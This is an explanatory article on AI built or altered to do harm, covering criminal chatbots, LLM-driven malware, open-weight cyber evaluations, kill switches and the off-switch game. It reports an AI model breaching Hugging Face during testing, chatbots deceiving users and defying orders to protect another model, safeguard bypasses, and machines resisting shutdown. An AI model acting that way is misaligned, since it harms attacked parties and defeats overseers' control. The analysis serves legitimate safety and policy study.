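# Governing malicious AI: why oversight fails to bind systems built to do harm, and what can be done instead

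## What is malicious AI, and how does it differ from AI that goes wrong?

Malicious AI is an AI system that someone has built or altered to do harm. That person, group or state is called a hostile developer, though some writers prefer "rogue developer". The term "malicious AI" excludes most of what people worry about with AI, such as a chatbot that invents facts or a swindler who uses an ordinary chatbot to write letters, because the developers in those cases do not want the harm to happen.

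AI oversight has evolved around developers of that sort. An oversight scheme is any arrangement that lets people or institutions monitor an AI system or its developer and intervene. Most schemes rely on the developer to run tests, keep records and fix faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. The report found that such efforts were still largely voluntary, although a few governments were beginning to write parts of them into law.

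Misuse is harmful use of a system whose developer did not intend the harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion among the documented criminal uses of AI. For example, a fraudster asks a commercial chatbot for a convincing letter from the victim's bank, and the chatbot writes it. The company behind the chatbot can train it to refuse such requests, search its logs for them and close the fraudster's account.

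Misaligned AI pursues goals its developer did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models. The response depended on a developer that wanted the breach to stop. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done, and with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help in repairing the damage.

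Malicious AI has no such developer behind it. An early, weak example appeared in 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how an open-source project turned the model into an autonomous agent, named it ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or break into computers, and its makers may well have been joking. The same paper describes a more worrying case from 2022, in which researchers who meant no harm altered a drug-design system to favour toxic molecules. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, which showed some of the ability to do harm that ChaosGPT lacked. Criminals have since combined that kind of ability with harmful intent on a smaller scale.

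Once a system is running, a bystander may be unable to tell malice from misalignment. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) says people may be unable to keep an autonomous system with bad goals in check, whether those goals came from malicious actors or from an accident. The two cases differ in who is behind the system and whether they would help to stop it.

### How researchers came to the distinction

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways AI systems become dangerous into eight pathways, based on timing (before or after deployment) and cause: someone's intent, someone's mistake, the environment, or changes the system made to itself. He thought the deliberate pathways were the hardest to defend against, because someone who wants to build a dangerous system can include every fault that others introduce by accident. He also noted that people often answer warnings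 about AI by saying the feared dangers are side effects that may never appear, a reply that doesn't apply to systems designed to be dangerous.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, later used his grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes. But the grid puts a person who uses a language model to write fake news on the same pathway as a hacker who rewrites a system's goals, although only the fake-news writer may still depend on a developer who could step in.

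A year later Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, complained that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make a safe machine while none, as far as they knew, examined how someone might make a malevolent one. That gap would seem odd in computer security, where researchers routinely study attacks. Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld any design detail that would help an attacker. They also observed that a group that wanted to build such a system would have good reason to prevent the creation of an international review board.

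In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly arrive within five years. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, allow more people to carry them out and make the culprits harder to identify. They also doubted that anyone could easily hold the technology back, since other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. They defined "malicious use" as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which covers people who commit fraud with a chatbot as well as developers who build AI to do harm. Much later writing uses the same definition, so statistics about "malicious use" often describe the misuse of AI rather than AI built to do harm.

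No definition cleanly separates malicious AI from ordinary weapons. Brundage and colleagues count an outcome as harmful "from the victim's point of view", and on that reading a lawful army's targeting software is malicious AI. Yampolskiy wrote that telling a malevolent system from a merely better weapon becomes an important question in its own right. The answer is usually obvious for lone attackers and criminal gangs, but often not for states.

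### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. It stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which set the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it without asking the company that made it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few hostile developers could pay that, but most can start from somebody else's work. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can then change how it behaves at a small fraction of the original cost. Both also have good uses. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own premises can run a downloaded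 model there, and a small team can adapt one to a language that the big companies neglect.

Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Some are trained into the model itself, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Others are applied on the developer's computers, such as filters on inputs and outputs, logs of what users do, and account bans. Only the first kind comes with the weights when someone downloads them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that after release, the developer can no longer see who is using the model, trace abuse to its source or take the model back. This account is more telling because it comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Safety training still applies after release, but further training can undo it.

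A company can also open a closed model whenever it likes, but nobody can reverse the release. This matters because open models are capable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits misuse less than it might seem to, because one capable team can alter a model and republish it for everyone else.

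### Who the hostile developers are

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed people who might want a malevolent AI, including armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults, people looking for a way to die, and safety researchers who might build a dangerous system to justify their funding. These groups differ in how much they can spend, what they want, and whether they care about the threat of punishment, and those differences matter more than the list itself. The ratings below are broad judgements, and individual cases will vary.

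| Hostile developer | Resources | Motive | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Small: downloaded models, published tools, rented computing power | Grievance, hatred, notoriety, sometimes a wish to die | High once police identify the person, but little deterrent to someone who expects to die |
| Criminal group | Moderate: hired specialists, tools bought from other criminals | Money | Uneven: low where the group works from a country that will not pursue it |
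| Terrorist group | Varied, occasionally large | Political or religious aims, at the extreme mass death | High, though members may accept it |
| State | Very large: chips, data, staff, secrecy | Military advantage, sabotage of rivals, control of its own population | Very low: it writes its own laws, and other states can do little beyond sanctions or retaliation |
| Insider at a legitimate company | The employer's weights, code and computers | Money, grievance, ideology, outside pressure | High: the employer knows who has access |

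People find the terrorist row the hardest to believe, but there is a historical example. In March 1995, members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, a motive that gives a group no reason to bargain.

Insiders are easy to overlook because they work inside organisations that oversight does reach. Yampolskiy lists a programmer, a tester and "even janitor" as people with enough access to sabotage a system in development. A well-meaning company may therefore release a system that an insider has altered to serve someone else's purpose.

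These types also trade with one another. Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so the resources in the table are a poor guide to what a lone individual can obtain. Some people who would release a dangerous system are not hostile. Hendrycks and colleagues describe enthusiasts who want AI development without any restrictions, and others who may come to believe that AI systems deserve their liberty. They fall outside the definition of a hostile developer, but the systems they release could do as much harm.

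### Bengio's argument

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, gave the best-known argument for taking the hostile developer seriously. He published it in 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. By a "potentially rogue AI" he means an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, whoever intended it. The argument goes like this:

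1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would go on to surpass people. It can copy itself across many machines, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any human could.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Combine that with step 2, and someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
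4. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
5. A rogue system therefore becomes possible as soon as people know the principles for building superintelligence.
6. The fastest way from possible to actual is for someone with the skill and the means to build one on purpose, with destruction as its goal.

The argument depends most on step 6. Bengio thinks people who want mass destruction have been held back because they are rare and lack the means. He thinks a publicly available recipe would give them the means. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of capital and expertise and destroy one city or region per bomb.

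Even if very few people would use the recipe to destroy, someone probably will once enough people have it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million with access would do so, each deciding independently. If n people have access, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n. That is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand people, 63 per cent for a million, and close to certainty for ten million. The risk rises only because more people have access. Bengio estimates in his follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that restricting access by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall risk by almost as much.

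The follow-up also explains why research on safe AI cannot solve the problem by itself: a safe design protects people only if everyone keeps to it. Bengio is fairly confident that people could build a very capable system that only answers questions and has no goals of its own. But someone could write a simple program around it that queries it for ways to reach a goal and acts on the answers.

He offers a formula for the whole risk, made of four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman system at a price a midsize company could pay. B is the chance that, given A, someone deliberately sets such a system a catastrophic goal. C is the chance that, given A, someone makes one that is autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences save us anyway. The risk is then roughly:

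A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D)

With invented figures of 50 per cent each for A, B and C and 80 per cent for D, the risk is 7.5 per cent. If misalignment never happens, C is zero, but the risk falls only to 5 per cent because B is unchanged. The formula is crude. It treats B and C as independent, and it uses the same D for accidents and attacks, although an attacker who has studied the defences should get past them more often. Using the same D therefore probably understates the risk of deliberate harm.

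Two parts of the argument are open to dispute. The recipe may never become cheap enough for a lone attacker, and the defences may be stronger than the argument assumes, particularly if well-intentioned people control most powerful AI systems and can use them as counterweights, meaning AI systems that prevent, detect or repair the harm done by others. Bengio accepts that such systems would help but would not rely on them alone. Steps 1 to 5 are needed only for the largest catastrophes. A hostile developer with more modest aims, such as emptying bank accounts or shutting down a hospital's computers, needs no superintelligence, and the point about access applies to them too.

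When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI had the models and the records, and it wanted to know what had gone wrong. A hostile developer would have the same kind of access but want the harm to continue, so binding its systems would require measures that work without its cooperation.

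## What malicious AI exists, and how capable can it become?

Most malicious AI found so far has modest capabilities. Criminals rent out chatbots that write scam letters on request, hackers have made programs that query a language model while they run, and offenders use image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. In nearly every case where the underlying model has been identified, the builder had altered an existing model or built software around one. If that pattern holds, malicious AI can become about as capable as the best model a hostile developer can obtain. Much then depends on how long it takes a free model to match a leading company's new one.

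### Chatbots sold to criminals

In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. When SlashNext's researchers asked for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, WormGPT wrote a persuasive one. The seller said WormGPT ran on a version of GPT-J further trained on material about malware. The research group EleutherAI had released GPT-J as an open-weight model in 2021, and it was already weak by 2023 standards. Subscriptions to WormGPT cost roughly 60 to 100 euros a month. Its maker shut the service that August after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him, and blamed the publicity.

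Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two of their chatbots and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other was little more than a set of instructions given to Grok, xAI's commercial model. xAI could close the account behind the Grok version, but Mistral cannot switch off a copy of Mixtral on someone else's computer.

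Sellers in this market exaggerate. In 2023, the security firm Trend Micro could find no proof that several of the advertised products worked. The maker of Xanthorox, a tool that appeared in 2025, advertised it as a custom-built system on private servers, but Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that it relied on commercial products from other companies, including Google's Gemini.

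### Malware that calls a language model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that got some of its commands from a language model while it ran, instead of carrying them all with it as ordinary malware does. Attackers had emailed the program, which the team named LameHug, to government officials. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent plain-language requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. It reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so it depended on Hugging Face continuing to process its requests.

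The next well-known case was PromptLock, ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its attack scripts. The security firm ESET announced it in August 2025, and researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype. That November Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, and judged that it was still experimental. A catalogue of malicious AI therefore mixes tools that people have used on victims with demonstrations and unfinished work, and news reports rarely distinguish between them.

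### Image generators made for child abuse material

Among malicious uses of AI, generating child sexual abuse material does the clearest harm and needs the least advanced technology. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. Offenders worked mainly with altered versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights the company Stability AI had helped to publish in 2022. The foundation also found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

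A generator of this kind runs on a home computer and neither plans nor acts on its own. Its builders gain little from keeping up with the best commercial models, because a model from 2022 could already do what they wanted. Tests of AI capabilities therefore provide very little information about the type of malicious AI with the most documented victims.

### Did anyone build these systems from scratch?

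The table below shows what each system ran on. It includes ChaosGPT, a 2023 stunt, as an early attempt at an autonomous system with a harmful goal.

| System | Reported | Model underneath | Could anyone cut it off from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J (open-weight) | No |
| ChaosGPT | 2023 | GPT-4 (closed) | Yes, OpenAI |
| Generators of abuse images | 2023 onwards | Mainly Stable Diffusion (open-weight) | No |
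| Later WormGPT variants | 2025 | Mixtral (open-weight); Grok (closed) | Mixtral: not a private copy. Grok: yes, xAI |
| LameHug | 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Yes, Hugging Face, for as long as the program used its servers |
| PromptLock (research prototype) | 2025 | gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | No |
| PROMPTFLUX | 2025 | Gemini (closed) | Yes, Google |
| Xanthorox | 2025 | Gemini and other commercial products | Yes, the providers |

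None of these builders trained a model from scratch. In the 2022 experiment that produced candidate chemical weapons, the researchers likewise redirected a drug-design system they already had.

The public record supports the claim well for large models that can write, program and plan, at least when the users are criminals and individuals. Investigators first catch people who are careless or who advertise on forums, and are much less likely to find a state laboratory that works in secret. A government that had trained its own model for sabotage would therefore be missing from this table. The claim also applies mainly to general-purpose models, because a small network that does one job, such as recognising a face or guessing passwords, costs so little to train that nobody would need to borrow one.

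### Four routes to a capable system

A hostile developer who wants a model more capable than an old chatbot can train one, adapt an open-weight model, steal the weights of a closed model, or buy access from a reseller. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Route | Cost to the hostile developer | What it yields | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system | Anything up to the frontier, with no safeguards in it | Chip suppliers, data-centre operators, staff |
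| Adapting an open-weight model | Nothing for the weights; a few hundred thousand dollars for a suitable server, or far less to rent one | Roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier | Almost nobody, if the developer owns the hardware |
| Stealing weights | The cost of the break-in, then of the hardware | The victim's best model | The victim, possibly too late |
| Buying resold access | As little as tens of dollars a month | A current commercial model, with at least some safeguards still working | The model's provider, through its logs |

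Training a new model is the most visible way to obtain malicious AI because it requires thousands of advanced chips, which few companies supply, and a building with enough electricity to run them. States can manage that, but it makes little sense for anyone else while good models are free.

Theft offers the most capability for the money, and it has happened. In 2022 intruders stole image models from the company NovelAI, and copies soon circulated online. The weights of LLaMA, a language model Meta had shared only with approved researchers, leaked in March 2023 without a break-in. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. But the leading companies guard their newest models much more closely than NovelAI did, and a thief still needs the hardware to run a stolen model.

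Resold access to AI models usually starts with someone else's account. In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit alleging that a group had used stolen customer credentials to enter its AI service and then sold that access to others. The buyers got a strong model cheaply, but every request still passed through Microsoft's computers, which allowed the company to build its case.

Saxe discusses that exposure in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a June 2026 essay about one of Z.ai's open-weight models. Before GLM-5.2, he argues, attackers who wanted a first-rate AI agent had to work inside a "panopticon". They could open false accounts and talk a model into helping, but the provider logged what they did, and defenders could later learn their methods and targets from the logs. In his view, GLM-5.2 was the first downloadable model widely regarded as good enough for long,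 semi-autonomous work, and it runs privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. At 2025 prices, such a server cost about as much as a house to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent.

Saxe also expected criminals to sell access to privately run open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Such a service would be as cheap as resold access and as private as a model on one's own hardware, since only the criminal running it would hold the logs. Buyers would not need a server or the skill to set up the model. His essay is a forecast by someone who wants defenders to get better models sooner, and he may have overrated how much the fear of logs had held attackers back. His account of which routes leave records is sound even if the forecast is wrong.

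### How far open-weight models trail

Because adaptation is cheap and hard to detect, what malicious AI can do depends heavily on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured their capability for computer attacks only. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* expresses the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. For example, an open-weight model released in June that performs like a closed model released in February is four months behind.

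The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

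The other kind of test measured whether a model could complete an attack from start to finish. AISI's experts built simulated networks for this, and the one it reports in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept level with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new.

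AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro, although 840 runs are of little use if they all stall at the same place.

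How much the gap narrowed is less certain. The July figure rests on two open models, its range overlaps with the earlier one, and AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Its researchers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the lower end of the range. CAISI also put the model level with Opus 4.6 in computer attacks. It put GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which was two months older than Opus 4.6, so the model was closer to the frontier in attacking computers than in general.

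A later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is longer, at 6 to 7 months. It is based on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, with Z.ai's next model included. Different tests produce different gaps, so a difference of a month or two isn't enough to show a trend. In all these estimates, the delay is well under a year.

A hostile developer who adapts open-weight models can build a system about as capable as the best publicly released closed models were some months earlier, because open models lag behind closed ones. With a delay of six months, a system built in December has roughly the abilities that the leading companies were selling in June. This estimate assumes that strong open models keep being published, which depends on the choices of a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. It also leaves out theft of closed models, which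 would cut the delay to almost nothing.

If the frontier moves faster while L stays the same, defenders with the newest closed models will have a larger advantage for those six months. But attackers will also gain more with each open release, and an organisation that hasn't fixed its systems within that time gets no benefit. AISI measured only computer attacks and says its result cannot be extended to other abilities. In biology or chemistry, a hostile developer would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, however capable the model.

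### GLM-5.3

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in attacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned alongside its July figures that it could not predict from its tests of GLM-5.2 whether open models would make the same jump. Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview risky enough to give only to chosen defenders, through Project Glasswing.

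Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the summer but withheld the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained GLM-5.3 to do this by having it practise in controlled environments, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai presented the model as a help to defenders, but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

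Z.ai's own scores already showed that, relative to Anthropic's later Mythos 5, GLM-5.3 was stronger at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company reported 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, or exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so extra time did not close the gap.

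Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help. In 410 attempts it produced 50 working browser exploits, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Browsers are used by almost everyone, and they are hard to exploit because their makers have spent years securing them. The difference of six could be chance if both models made the same number of attempts. On this test, a free model had roughly caught up with one that Anthropic had refused to release generally about five months earlier.

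About seven in eight of those attempts failed, but software can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 50/410, or about 12 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.88^20, or roughly 92 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails on a hard flaw will probably fail on it again, so the true figure is lower for some targets and higher for others. Cost is no great obstacle either. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of $20.40 for one reliable attack on Google's Chrome browser with Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3.

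The safeguards were weak as well. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This changes little for a skilled hostile developer, who could retrain the model anyway, but it matters more for people without that skill, who could use the model unmodified. According to Le Fil IA, altered versions were already circulating online.

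Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so its verdict deserves some suspicion, but others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had published a separate assessment on 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for computer attacks that it had evaluated. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's decision to delay the model's release also suggests that the danger is real, because Z.ai had a strong commercial reason to play it down.

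The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which the model had to choose a path, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once and never completed the other ten, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the three it completed, the model moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data.

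In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which let it spot what had changed. Remembered code would help much less against a company's private software, so tests built on public code probably overstate what GLM-5.3 or any other model could do there. Irregular had seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so comparisons between models are less distorted than absolute scores.

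### Capability and observed harm

None of these tests involved a real victim. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A real attacker also needs a worthwhile target, a way to turn access into money or damage, and some luck.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, saw little public evidence of serious attacks to match the alarm about open-weight models in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026). He had made a related argument after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to 4o4-ai's summary of that argument, *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he thought critics wrongly assumed that anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its real-world power, which depends on computing resources and the tools around the model. He does not deny that the abilities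 are spreading, and described GLM-5.3 as a step towards "inevitable proliferation", according to an article carried by traeai.

The tests partly support Lambert. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Better tools might fix a failure of planning, so part of the danger may depend on software that attackers have not yet written. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports a reassuring result. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, achieved the most severe outcome in none of 41 test cases, while the best closed models did so in about 20. But Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests, and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Lambert's point about computing power looks weaker, because any criminal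 can afford a $46 run and a group that cannot afford to buy a server can rent one.

Lambert's observation is also hard to interpret because some attacks leave much less public evidence than others. The fullest public account of an AI-run espionage campaign came from Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic could write it because the attackers, whom it identified as a Chinese state group, had used Claude on its servers. Had they run an open-weight model privately, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' machines, which seldom show whether a person or a program typed the commands. Companies that are broken into also often say little about it. A lack of public evidence therefore counts strongly against a wave of spectacular attacks, which nobody could hide, but only weakly against quiet theft.

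Reports from earlier in 2026 are consistent with early, uneven malicious use of AI. In June, researchers told Axios that most of the AI-made exploits and malware they had seen in real attacks were not yet very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In the summer, the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

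On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, two of the four routes described above. The centre sees incidents that never become public, so its report is stronger evidence than a count of news stories. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It did not say how many of the attacks used a system built to do harm and how many misused an ordinary one.

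Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The article says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though this is a judgement rather than a finding in each case. A single flaw in a widely used product can also produce hundreds of reports at once, so AI alone may not explain the eightfold rise.

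On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). This was more serious than a general rise in crime, because infrastructure operators are the victims people worry about most. But a warning about targets does not establish how often the attackers got in or what damage they did. Agencies issue warnings to prevent damage, so this one would be justified even if every attack so far had failed.

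The British and American statements came after Lambert wrote, and they weaken his case but don't overturn it. The attacks have grown in number, but the British say most are still the kind that a well-run organisation can stop. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months by then. In June, Tom Uren was already urging governments in Lawfare to prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He called the effort to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

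## Why can a fail-safe not bind a system built to do harm?

A fail-safe is a mechanism meant to stop a system or make it harmless when something goes wrong. A lift, for example, has brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps. They work because the manufacturer fitted them, the building's owner pays someone to inspect them, and neither wants the lift to fall. People now ask for a similar mechanism in AI, usually called a "kill switch". President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them".

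Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no AI kill switch exists. A powerful AI system runs across many computers, so a company can't shut the whole system down by turning off one of them. Companies are instead trying out layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and cut off the computing resources they need. This is hard even for a company that badly wants it to work. A hostile developer can build a system without these defences. It also has no use for a mechanism that acts "when something goes wrong", because it intends the harm that others would count as a failure.

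How far a hostile developer can escape a fail-safe depends on where it sits. The table below lists four places, from inside the AI system outwards.

| Where the fail-safe sits | Examples | Who must install it | Who can remove it | What is left when the builder is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Refusing harmful requests, accepting shutdown | Whoever trains the model | Anyone who holds the weights | Almost nothing, if the builder holds the weights |
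| The service that runs the model | Filters, logs, account bans, a shutdown command | The company that hosts the model | The same company | Most of it if the builder rents the model; nothing if the builder runs a private copy |
| The hardware | A remote shutdown built into AI chips | The chip maker | The chip maker, or anyone who can defeat the chip's protection against tampering | Possibly a good deal, but only on chips made with the switch |
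| The outside systems that the AI acts on | Software updates, login checks, limits on bank transfers | The people and organisations that might be attacked | The same people, or an attacker who has already broken in | All of it, but each target has to protect itself |

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) call a kill switch internal if it changes the AI agent itself, which requires privileged access to the model, and external if it works only through what the agent encounters. They argue that only external methods are practical against a malicious AI, because the defender cannot access its internals.

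### The model's training

A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but AISI says that people who hold the weights can often reverse them easily. Sometimes the model has few refusals to reverse. Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Training is unreliable even when the developer means well. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The chatbots' developers presumably didn't want this and can try to correct it with better training, but a hostile developer has no reason to do so.

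### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to study why a machine would let anyone switch it off. It starts from the observation that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown. Almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper quotes its coauthor Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

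The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. The robot aims to benefit the human but isn't sure what the human wants. The payoff is zero if the robot is switched off.

Suppose the robot is a program that manages a company's files, and it is considering whether to delete a large archive. It puts the chance that the archive is junk at 0.6, in which case deleting it is worth +10 to the company. It puts the chance that someone still needs the archive at 0.4, in which case deleting it is worth −20. The manager knows which is true. The three options are then worth:

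- Delete at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Wait for the manager, who allows the deletion if the archive is junk and stops it if not: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

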